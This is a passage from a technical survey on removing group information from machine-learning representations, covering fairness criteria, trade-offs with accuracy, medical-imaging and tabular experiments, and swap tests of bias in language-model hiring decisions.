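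The paper also requires the groups' distributions to be permutations of each other, meaning that the same list of probabilities describes every group. The edit can then match each representation in one group with an equally common one in the other. The paper concludes that the ceiling can't be reached if the lists differ, but its argument covers only deterministic edits, and a randomised edit can still reach it. Suppose men have two equally common representations, while 90% of women have one representation and 10% have another. The table gives an edit that assigns people at random to three new values, u, v and w.

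| Original representation | Becomes u | Becomes v | Becomes w |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men, first (50% of men) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Men, second (50% of men) | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Women, first (90% of women) | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Women, second (10% of women) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In both groups, 50% of people end up with u, 40% with v and 10% with w, so the new value is independent of sex. Anyone who knows a person's sex and new value can still work out the original representation, which is the condition for reaching the ceiling.

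The ceiling is a poor guide to accuracy on a particular task, because even an edit that reaches it can make the task impossible. In the earlier example with four values, an edit could merge qualified men with unqualified women, and unqualified men with qualified women. This edit would also remove sex completely and keep one bit. But half the people with each new value would be qualified, so a classifier that did not know their sex could only guess.

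The paper's edits reached the ceiling on synthetic data when the groups had equal distributions. On real representations, the edits were used to remove gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. The edits left less group information than five earlier methods and kept about as much other information as the nonlinear ones. The true probabilities are unknown for real representations, so they had to be estimated, and the theoretical guarantee does not carry over.

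### Why useful removal may be unable to avoid harm

Jones and colleagues argue that removal cannot be both useful and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. They divide a medical image into disease features, which the disease causes, and group features, which group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion itself is a disease feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is a group feature. They call removal *effective* if it eliminates group information that ordinary training would have encoded. They call it *harmless* if the representation keeps all the information in the image about the diagnosis. The argument is as follows:

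1. Ordinary training encodes only features that help predict the diagnosis. If removal is effective, group features must therefore help in the training data.
2. After removal, the representation depends only on disease features. If removal is harmless, group features must therefore add nothing in the test data.
3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, group features cannot help in one and add nothing in the other.

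When prevalence differs between groups, the signs of a disease also help to predict the group, just as qualifications did among the 200 applicants. Removing all group information must therefore remove some disease information too. The second step overlooks this because it assumes that disease features contain no group information. Differences in prevalence are one of the three kinds of bias that Jones and colleagues analyse, so the problem arises within their own framework.

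Their conclusion still holds, because it does not require dividing the features. If removal is harmless, the edited representation is enough to calculate the probability of disease as accurately as the full image allows. Since the edited representation is independent of the group, that probability must be too. A model that encoded only that probability would therefore have no group information to remove. This version of the argument needs a slightly stronger form of the assumption in the first step, namely that ordinary training encodes the probability of disease and nothing else.

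That assumption is weak. Ravichander and colleagues could still detect grammatical tense in models whose task did not depend on it, and Parikh and colleagues report that all their ordinary models encoded group membership more strongly than accurate prediction required. Removing this surplus information need not harm accuracy. Jones and colleagues accept that a model with too little training data may encode irrelevant group information, and that removal could then help it learn from fewer examples. They doubt that this matters for large models trained to convergence on large datasets. It seems more likely to matter when a foundation model is fine-tuned on a small survey, because the model may keep a lot of information from pretraining.

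### Tests on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested their argument with 660 training runs on five datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal images. The groups differed by sex, race, age or skin type, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and group. For each combination, they compared ordinary training with adversarial removal and with a class-conditional version of it. They trained models on the original data and on three altered versions, and ran each setup with five random seeds.

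The alterations affected half of the patients with a disease in one group, such as women or patients with darker skin. All the tests used unaltered data. The table compares the accuracy of adversarial removal with that of ordinary training.

| Alteration to the training data | Kind of difference | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None added | No gain for either group, some losses |
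| Blurred images | Presentation | Gains for the altered group where group was easy to decode |
| Deleted patients | Prevalence | Little benefit |
| Relabelled as healthy | Annotation | Little benefit |

In the first row, where the training and test data match, removal did not help in any of the eleven combinations, which agrees with the theory. The losses were largest where the group was hard to decode from the images. The researchers suggest that the group signal in these datasets is more tightly entangled with the signs of disease, so removing it also damages those signs.

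When the training data were altered, the effect of removal depended just as much on how easily group membership could be decoded. Across the three alterations combined, removal raised accuracy for the altered group and left the other group's accuracy unchanged when membership was easy to decode. Both groups lost substantial accuracy when it was hard to decode. Class-conditional removal showed the same trends.

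In the altered training data, the added blur was a sign of both disease and the altered group, so a penalty on group information also discouraged the model from relying on blur. This plausibly explains the gains with blurred images, because blur was no longer a useful sign of disease in the test data. Real differences in how a disease presents may be harder to separate from the disease itself. The researchers also treated the original datasets as unbiased, although they note that real datasets usually contain some bias.

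The experiments used one set of training parameters, including the strength of the penalty, for all the datasets. A weaker penalty might have avoided some of the losses, and a stronger one might have removed the gains. Testing this requires varying the strength and plotting the results.

### Reading an accuracy-removal curve

An accuracy-removal curve shows how accuracy changes as a method removes more group information. Researchers usually train the model at several penalty weights and plot accuracy against decodability or a fairness gap. Akbari and colleagues get a curve from a single run of Obliviator, since each round removes a little more. Zhao and Gordon's results with adversarial training on the census data are a simple example. The demographic parity gap is in percentage points. The last row, calculated from the outcome rates, is for a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

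| Penalty weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |
| Constant prediction | 24.6% | 42.3% | 0 |

Most of the gap can be closed with little loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from zero to 5 narrows the gap by 15.7 points and adds 0.9 points of error. Raising it from 5 to 50 narrows the gap by only another 0.4 points and adds 3.5 points of error. That 0.4-point improvement may just be sampling error, which can shift the measured gap by about a point either way in a test set of 15,060 people. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) accounts for sampling error by calculating confidence intervals for the whole curve.

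Comparing methods at a single setting is poor evidence that one is better, because the result depends on which setting the researchers pick. Suppose a rival method has an error of 18% and a gap of 3.5 points. The adversarial method with a weight of 5 is better on both measures. But if researchers tested it only with a weight of 50, the rival could look preferable, with 2.1 points less error and a gap only 0.7 points wider. Similarly, Parikh and colleagues measured AUROC losses of 0.07 to 0.19 on tabular data at their strongest setting, but found better trade-offs at weaker ones.

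The same penalty weight can have very different effects in two methods, so matching the weights does not make a comparison fair. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares models by the fairness they achieve. It looks for *Pareto-efficient* settings, those for which no other tested setting does at least as well on both accuracy and fairness and better on one of them. In the census example, a weight of 0.1 is not efficient, because the model with no penalty has both a lower error and a smaller gap. The paper also found that which settings are efficient can depend on how accuracy is measured, so the choice of measure may change which method does better.

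The choice of probe matters too, so a fair comparison uses the same data, original model and probes for every method. It also varies each method's strength. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025), for example, varied the permitted unfairness for two algorithms and the penalty weight for a third.

If two curves cross, neither method is better everywhere. *Fair Enough* (2023) proposes a single score for the whole curve, based on its distance from an ideal point with the best performance and perfect fairness. Developers can restrict the score to the part of the curve they would accept, so that results with accuracy too low to be useful do not affect the comparison.

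A curve alone also cannot show whether a loss is unavoidable or due to a poor method. Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the data-space limit for several tasks and compared it with the results of existing methods for learning fair representations and of more than 1,000 pretrained models. Most were far from the limit, which suggests that much of their accuracy loss was avoidable.

Removal should also be compared with simple alternatives such as *postprocessing*, which leaves the representation alone and adjusts the model's decisions after training. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) found that a simple postprocessing method matched or beat every other fairness method it evaluated, on a variety of datasets. The standard version requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, so removal may be preferable when that information is unavailable.

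## Which fairness criteria hold after removal

People usually remove group membership to make decisions fairer, so accuracy is only part of the case for or against removal. Marginal and class-conditional invariance each guarantee one common fairness criterion and, when outcome rates differ between groups, rule out the others.

### From invariance to a criterion

Suppose the final classifier gives a person with representation z a positive prediction with probability s(z), and uses neither the group A nor group-specific thresholds. The share of positive predictions in group a is

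P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ_z s(z) · p(z | a)

Under marginal invariance p(z | a) is the same for every group, so this share is too. That is demographic parity. Among people with outcome y, the share is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Σ_z s(z) · p(z | y, a)

Under class-conditional invariance, p(z | y, a) is the same for every group a. Setting y = 1 gives equal true positive rates, and setting y = 0 gives equal false positive rates. Together, these two conditions are equalized odds.

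Both proofs fail if the classifier uses A. An employer who adds sex as an input alongside Z, or sets a lower threshold for men, can discriminate even if Z is perfectly invariant. The converse of each result is also false. Parity can hold without marginal invariance, because it requires only the selection rate to match across groups, not the whole distribution of Z.

### Conflicts when outcome rates differ

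Let T_a and F_a be the true and false positive rates in group a, and π_a the share with a positive outcome. The group's selection rate is

r_a = π_a T_a + (1 − π_a) F_a

If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same T and F, and the parity gap is

r₀ − r₁ = (π₀ − π₁)(T − F)

When outcome rates differ between groups, parity can hold as well only if T = F, which means that the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Among the 200 job applicants from earlier, the outcome rates differ by 0.3 and T − F is 0.6. Multiplying the two gives the 18-point gap between the selection rates of 50% and 32%. Since T − F is at most 1, the parity gap under class-conditional invariance can't exceed the gap in outcome rates, as Zhao and colleagues proved. Perfect prediction would produce a parity gap equal to the gap in outcome rates.

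If parity holds instead, the same formula for r_a gives

π₀(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − π₀)(F₀ − F₁) = (π₁ − π₀)(T₁ − F₁)

The left side is a weighted average of the differences in true and false positive rates, so at least one of those differences is as large as the right side. If a model satisfies parity among the applicants and T − F is 0.6 in either group, its equalized odds gap is at least 18 points. This minimum grows as the model gets better at distinguishing qualified from unqualified people.

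Marginal invariance also rules out calibration by group. A calibrated score must average 50% among the men and 20% among the women, but marginal invariance gives both groups the same average. Nisarg Shah, in lecture notes on classification, proves the equivalent result for yes-or-no decisions. If the share of qualified people among those selected is the same in both groups, and the share among those rejected is also the same in both groups, then equal selection rates imply that the groups have the same share of qualified people overall.

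Class-conditional invariance conflicts with calibration because of Bayes' rule:

P(Y = 1 | z, a) / P(Y = 0 | z, a) = [π_a / (1 − π_a)] · [p(z | Y = 1) / p(z | Y = 0)]

Only the second factor is the same for both groups. Among the applicants, being selected multiplies the odds of being qualified by 4, from 1 to 4 for men and from 1/4 to 1 for women, so 80% of the selected men but only 50% of the selected women were qualified. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) lists perfect prediction and equal outcome rates as the two exceptions.

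Calibrated scores can still lead to decisions that satisfy equalized odds. If the selected men score 0.8, the rejected men 0.2, the selected women 0.5 and the rejected women 0.06, each score matches the observed outcome rate, and a single threshold of 0.4 selects the same people as before. But the scores reveal everyone's sex, so no invariant representation could produce them.

### When outcome rates change

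Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a fixed model after outcome rates have changed within groups. They assume that the distribution of features given outcome and group doesn't change. Then p(z | y, a) doesn't change either, so class-conditional invariance and equalized odds survive the shift. Marginal invariance generally doesn't, because each group's overall distribution of Z is a mixture weighted by its outcome rate.

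The table shows what happens when the share of qualified women rises from 20% to 40% while the men's share stays at 50%. Both models select 80% of qualified men and 20% of unqualified men. The first model uses the same rates for women. The second selects 90% of qualified women and 40% of unqualified women to achieve parity.

| Model | Men selected | Women selected, before | Women selected, after |
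|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satisfies equalized odds | 50% | 32% | 44% |
| Satisfies parity at first | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The second model loses parity even though the groups have become more alike. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier can satisfy parity both before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. Here, that would require the share of qualified men to rise by about 17 points.

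Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern in tabular data. They trained models on data with equal outcome rates across groups, then tested them after deleting 75% of one group's positive examples. The marginal version's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional version's parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32, but its equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

Random deletion satisfies the assumption by design, but real changes may not. If doctors begin to diagnose milder cases, patients with the diagnosis will differ from those diagnosed earlier, and equalized odds may fail too.

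### Tests on seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of removal with ordinary training on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They trained on the tabular data under four conditions: natural outcome rates, equalised rates, and two in which they deleted 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate. For the X-rays, they used natural rates and a version in which they deleted half of the positive images of women. The outcome rates below are for the 50% condition.

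| Dataset | Size | Outcome | Groups | Outcome rates |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Women / men | 6% / 31% |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | High-level occupation | Women / men | 20% / 62% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime above the median | Areas with a smaller / larger Black population share | 15% / 69% |
| Taiwan credit | 30,000 | Default next month | Women / men | 12% / 25% |
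| COMPAS | 5,278 | Reoffending within two years | White / Black defendants | 24% / 54% |
| X-rays, lung fluid | 177,874 | Diagnosis | Women / men | 21% / 31% |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 184,989 | Diagnosis | Women / men | 9% / 16% |

The main removal method was *fair normalizing flows*, which estimates the groups' distributions and learns a transformation that brings them together. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the removal. On the X-rays, the researchers also tried MMD and adversarial penalties. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, trained the probes on separate data, and chose the decision threshold that maximised T − F on validation data.

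Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, marginal removal and class-conditional removal, in that order, with removal at its strongest setting.

| Dataset | Task AUROC | Best probe's AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
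| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, lung fluid | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
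| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The Dutch census shows the conflict most clearly. Marginal removal cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. On average, the model overestimated women's chance of having a high-level occupation by 22 percentage points and underestimated men's by the same amount. Class-conditional removal kept AUROC at 0.89 with an equalized odds gap of 0.03, but left most of the parity gap. Marginal removal also produced an equalized odds gap of 0.27 at natural outcome rates, so deleting positive examples did not create the conflict.

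On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, marginal removal narrowed the equalized odds gap. The X-ray results fit the minimum derived above. Outcome rates in those tasks differ by only 10 and 8 points, and T − F is typically about 0.5 when AUROC is about 0.83, so parity forces equalized odds gaps of only about 5 and 4 points. Ordinary training left gaps roughly twice that size. Marginal removal at γ = 0.5 narrowed them to 2 and 1 points, but at full strength they were 5 points, probably because the stronger setting overcorrected.

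The evidence for class-conditional removal is less consistent on the tabular data. In Communities and Crime, one group had fewer than 80 test examples with one of the outcomes, and results varied widely between seeds. Parikh and colleagues also list results for each seed, with equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch census, 0.07 to 0.08 on Taiwan credit and 0.12 on COMPAS. These results are less favourable than the averages in the table, although both describe the same condition and should agree. If the seed-by-seed figures are right, class-conditional removal did worse than ordinary training on Adult and no better on the Dutch census. The X-ray figures are better evidence because they agree throughout.

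The equalized odds gap also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap on Adult was only 0.06 after marginal removal, compared with 0.39 after ordinary training. But the model predicted a high income for very few people, and its accuracy of 78% was barely better than predicting a low income for everyone.

### How much group information remained

None of the methods in the main comparison removed all the group information. After marginal removal, the best probe's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. Much more group information could remain among people with the same outcome. After marginal removal on Adult, a probe that compared men and women with the same outcome reached 0.85, while the ordinary probe reached 0.58.

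After class-conditional removal on the X-rays, sex was harder to predict from the final score than from the representation. Within each diagnosis, the best probe for sex had an AUROC of about 0.6 from the representation but only 0.51 to 0.52 from the score. Equalized odds depends only on the score, so its gap could be small even though removal from the representation was incomplete.

A small fairness gap is poor evidence that group information has been removed. When Parikh and colleagues applied gradient reversal to a model that detects lung fluid, the parity gap was 0.07 and the equalized odds gap 0.03, but a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.95. They suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits from removal because the removal was incomplete. In a smaller comparison with one seed, Obliviator brought probes close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.51, but AUROC for the diagnosis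 fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.

A developer who needs only parity can avoid some of the loss by aligning the final score instead of the representation. On the Dutch census, this gave the same parity gap as aligning the representation (0.01), with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, but the equalized odds gap was 0.26. For equalized odds, aligning the score within each outcome worked about as well as aligning the representation, but equalizing only the average scores did not help.

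### Making the better-served group worse off

Under class-conditional invariance, every threshold has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, but those rates can be poor for both. If the input predicts the outcome less well for one group, perhaps because body tissue obscures more of the image, then predictions for the other group can be no better than the best possible predictions for the first.

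Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use *levelling down* to mean making a better-served group worse off in the name of fairness without helping anyone else. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose it identifies 90 of 100 future cancers in white patients and 70 of 100 in Black patients. Flagging more borderline cases among Black patients could raise their figure to 80 but would also cause more false alarms. If going further would cause too many false alarms, the only way left to close the gap is to miss 10 more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient.

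Levelling down is common because developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing the model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and in the better-served group this means turning uncertain positives into negatives. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gap partly by lowering the rate for the group that had been doing better. The usual reports don't show this because they give only the gap, not each group's rate.

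Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as identifying at least 85% of cancers in every group, without requiring higher rates to be lowered. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a related test, in which no group's error may be higher than under the original model.

The problem also arises in deployed systems that do not edit representations. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees ads for opportunities. The system improved the metrics in the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

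### Hiding differences in severity

Class-conditional invariance treats everyone with the same label as interchangeable, but one diagnosis can cover very different cases. Suppose that 80 of 100 sick men and 50 of 100 sick women have a severe form of a disease, and that the representation is "high" for severe cases and "low" for mild ones. The share of "high" values then differs between sick men and sick women. To achieve invariance without changing the men's values, the model must also assign "high" to 30 women with mild disease.

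The model can still diagnose all 200 patients correctly and satisfy equalized odds. But all the men whose value is now "high" have severe disease, while only 50 of the 80 women with that value do, so a hospital that used the representation to decide whom to treat first would make mistakes. Fairness tests based on the diagnosis can't detect this, because the diagnosis doesn't record severity.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that invariance may therefore require unequal treatment. In the example, a man with mild disease gets "low" while some women with equally mild disease get "high", and the encoder needs information about sex to make that distinction. Making a representation invariant is thus a different aim from keeping a model's output the same when only a name changes.

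### The case for removing excess information

Removing some group information is still justified despite these harms. If a representation encoded only the diagnosis, a probe for sex would have an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference in outcome rates, or about 0.55 for lung fluid. After ordinary training, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. Class-conditional removal lowered it to 0.60 and cut the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02, while lowering the AUROC for the diagnosis by only 0.01. On the Dutch census, a probe would reach 0.71 from the label alone and reached 0.77 after ordinary training, so there was much less excess group information to remove.

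The excess is a risk because a model can use group membership as a shortcut, relying on an association in the training data that does not hold elsewhere. Jones and colleagues found that removal did not improve accuracy when training and test data matched, so the reasons for removal are more equal error rates and protection against such shortcuts. Even on the X-rays, equalizing error rates worsened calibration. For lung fluid, the difference between the sexes in average prediction error rose from 1 to 7 percentage points after class-conditional removal.

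Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much group information as accurate, robust and fair prediction requires. They see no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional removal when outcome labels are available and outcome rates differ between groups. That advice is sound if the aim is equalized odds, but an organisation that must meet demographic parity would still need a method that targets it.

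### Why no representation is fair for every later task

Developers often want a representation that others can safely use for tasks not yet known. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that no useful representation can guarantee this.

A classifier can't satisfy demographic parity in every population unless it gives everyone the same prediction. If its predictions vary, some people in one group get a positive prediction and some in the other get a negative one. In a population made up only of these people, the parity gap is 100%. Real populations are less extreme, but the applicants for a loan or a university place do differ between branches, programmes and years.

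For equalized odds the problem remains even if the population is fixed. Suppose Z perfectly records two outcomes, such as whether applicants are qualified for a programming job (Y₁) and for a sales job (Y₂), and that every combination of the two occurs in both groups. The proof has three steps:

1. Someone hiring programmers could use Z to select the people qualified for sales. For this choice to satisfy equalized odds, Y₂ must be independent of the group given Y₁.
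2. Someone hiring salespeople could do the reverse, so Y₁ must also be independent of the group given Y₂.
3. These two sets of conditional probabilities determine how common each combination of Y₁ and Y₂ is. Every combination must therefore be equally common in both groups, and so must each outcome.

If either outcome rate differs between the groups, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both jobs and also guarantee equalized odds for both. The theorem's guarantee is demanding because it covers every classifier someone could build from Z, including a deliberately discriminatory one.

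Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, show that weaker guarantees are possible if the population does not change. They measure how far Z is from marginal invariance (α) and from predicting the later task's outcome perfectly (β). Seven kinds of unfairness, including gaps in selection rates, error rates and calibration, are then at most a constant times the larger of α and β.

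A small α is not enough by itself. The edit described earlier, which merges qualified men with unqualified women and unqualified men with qualified women, achieves marginal invariance but lets a classifier select all the qualified men and none of the qualified women. Shen and colleagues consider such cases less worrying because Z does not predict the outcome, so nobody is likely to deploy the classifier. For tasks that Z predicts well, α and β can both be zero only if the two groups have equal outcome rates. A developer who doesn't know the later task can't know whether those rates are equal.

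## Making hiring decisions ignore names and other group cues

Demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups of different people. Another goal concerns a single application: the decision should stay the same when only the applicant's name, pronouns or another group cue changes. A *swap test* checks this by giving a model two versions of an application that differ only in the cue. If c is the cue and r is the rest of the application, a decision rule f passes when

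f(r, c) = f(r, c′) for every r and every pair of cues c and c′

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls the general form of this requirement *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction.

A model can pass a test that changes the names on résumés and still select groups at different rates. Suppose 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have a career break, and a model rejects everyone with a break and selects everyone else. It selects 90 men and 70 women, even though changing the name on a résumé never changes its decision.

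A model can also satisfy group fairness criteria when its decisions depend on sex. Suppose it selects men with odd application numbers and women with even ones. If the numbers are random, it selects half of the qualified and half of the unqualified applicants in each group, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Yet changing an applicant's sex reverses every decision. More generally, Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that counterfactual invariance implies certain conditional independences, but those independences don't limit how often changing group membership changes the decision.

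### Measuring the gap with paired résumés

Swap tests of hiring are older than language models. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. If b counts the pairs in which only the White version gets a callback and c those in which only the Black version does, the gap among n pairs is

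gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. The change of direction is less certain than it appears, because only one model represents the earlier period.

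Names can change many decisions even when the gap is small, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 3.0 points, but its decision differed between the two versions in 15% of pairs (3,643). Some of those differences may have nothing to do with race, because swapping one White name for another can also change a decision.

The format of the test also affects how much discrimination it appears to find. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared versions of résumés with and without a section on community activities and interests. When models had to pick one, they usually picked whichever came first, and one comparison between groups produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

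### Realistic prompts bring gaps back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a model can pass a swap test with a simple prompt and fail with a more realistic one. They took up to 120 real résumés of IT workers and gave each names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The models then decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fair hiring.

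With simple prompts, average race gaps were about two points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the average gap rose to between 7 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to almost 12 points for the open model Mistral Small. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

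Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gap to between 0 and 4 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised it to between 5 and 8 points. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated method to search the same dataset for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, and found a preference for women in five of seven models.

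### Shifting activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' *activations*, the vectors that a language model computes for each piece of text at each layer. They calculated the edit from short invented scenarios, not from the résumés, to see whether it would carry over. For each layer, the procedure for race is:

1. Run the model on scenarios about White and Black people and compute each group's mean activation, μ₊ and μ₋.
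2. Divide each coordinate of μ₊ − μ₋ by that coordinate's standard deviation, then scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, m = ½(uᵀμ₊ + uᵀμ₋).
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace every activation z with z′ = z − (uᵀz − m)u.

The last step sets the component along u to m for everyone. If the component averages 6 for White names and 2 for Black names, m is 4, and every activation gets that value. An ordinary projection sets the component to zero instead, which is unusual for either group, and doing this badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks repeat the procedure for gender and subtract both adjustments together.

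The table shows the race gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a gap in favour of Black candidates. In the last two columns, the résumés had no names, and the only cue was membership of the alumni network of a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or of Georgetown or Emory.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's text | Same, edited | College cue | Same, edited |
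|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The college result is the strongest evidence for the method, because the edit reduced the effect of a cue absent from the data used to find the direction. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but a direction calculated from race would be unlikely to remove a preference based only on those.

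Karvonen and Marks's claim that the remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points is true only of averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. Each of these results comes from about 220 pairs, so chance explains some of the variation.

General ability fell only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, scores dropped by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

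The edit had a larger effect on how many people the models accepted. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates, and after the edit it accepted 67% of both. Mistral Small's rates went from 34% and 46% to 33% for both groups, so the gap closed almost entirely because the model accepted fewer Black candidates. Neither model's new rate fell between its two original rates, even though the edit moved the activations to a midpoint. The experiment had no record of who was qualified, so it cannot show whether the new decisions were better or worse.

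An employer also needs access to a model's weights to edit its activations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that users of closed models can do little except change the prompt.

### Removing cues before training

A developer who trains a scoring model can instead remove the cues from its input. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared this with adversarial removal on 24,000 synthetic profiles, each with a biography and seven ratings for qualities such as education and experience. The correct scores did not depend on gender, but the researchers also created a biased set in which women scored lower. They trained a scoring model on top of a frozen language model and used it to shortlist 500 candidates.

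The researchers found the cues using a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. The influential words included "husband", "children" and "family" for women and "engineering" and "economics" for men in some sectors. They masked such words, along with names, and retrained the scoring model on the same biased scores. The table gives results with BERT as the language model. Recall is the share of the best candidates, according to the correct scores, who made the shortlist.

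| Training scores | Removal | Men on the shortlist | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | None | 48.6% | 78.2% |
| Biased | None | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Biased | Masked words | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| Biased | Adversarial | 54.2% | 83.0% |

Masking produced a more equal shortlist than adversarial training, but adversarial training found more of the best candidates. It even beat the model trained on correct scores, which suggests that the penalty helped training in a way that had little to do with gender. The pattern was the same with a second language model.

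Masking worked much better here than in the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, where deleting names and gendered words barely reduced bias in predicted occupations. This is probably because Peña and colleagues added a bias that only gender could explain, so hiding gender leaves the scoring model nothing to learn the bias from. In real biographies, gender is also related to the work people do.

Unlike editing activations, masking names guarantees that swapping them won't change a model's decision, because the model never receives them. This guarantee covers only the cues the developer removed.

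### Which cues drive the gap

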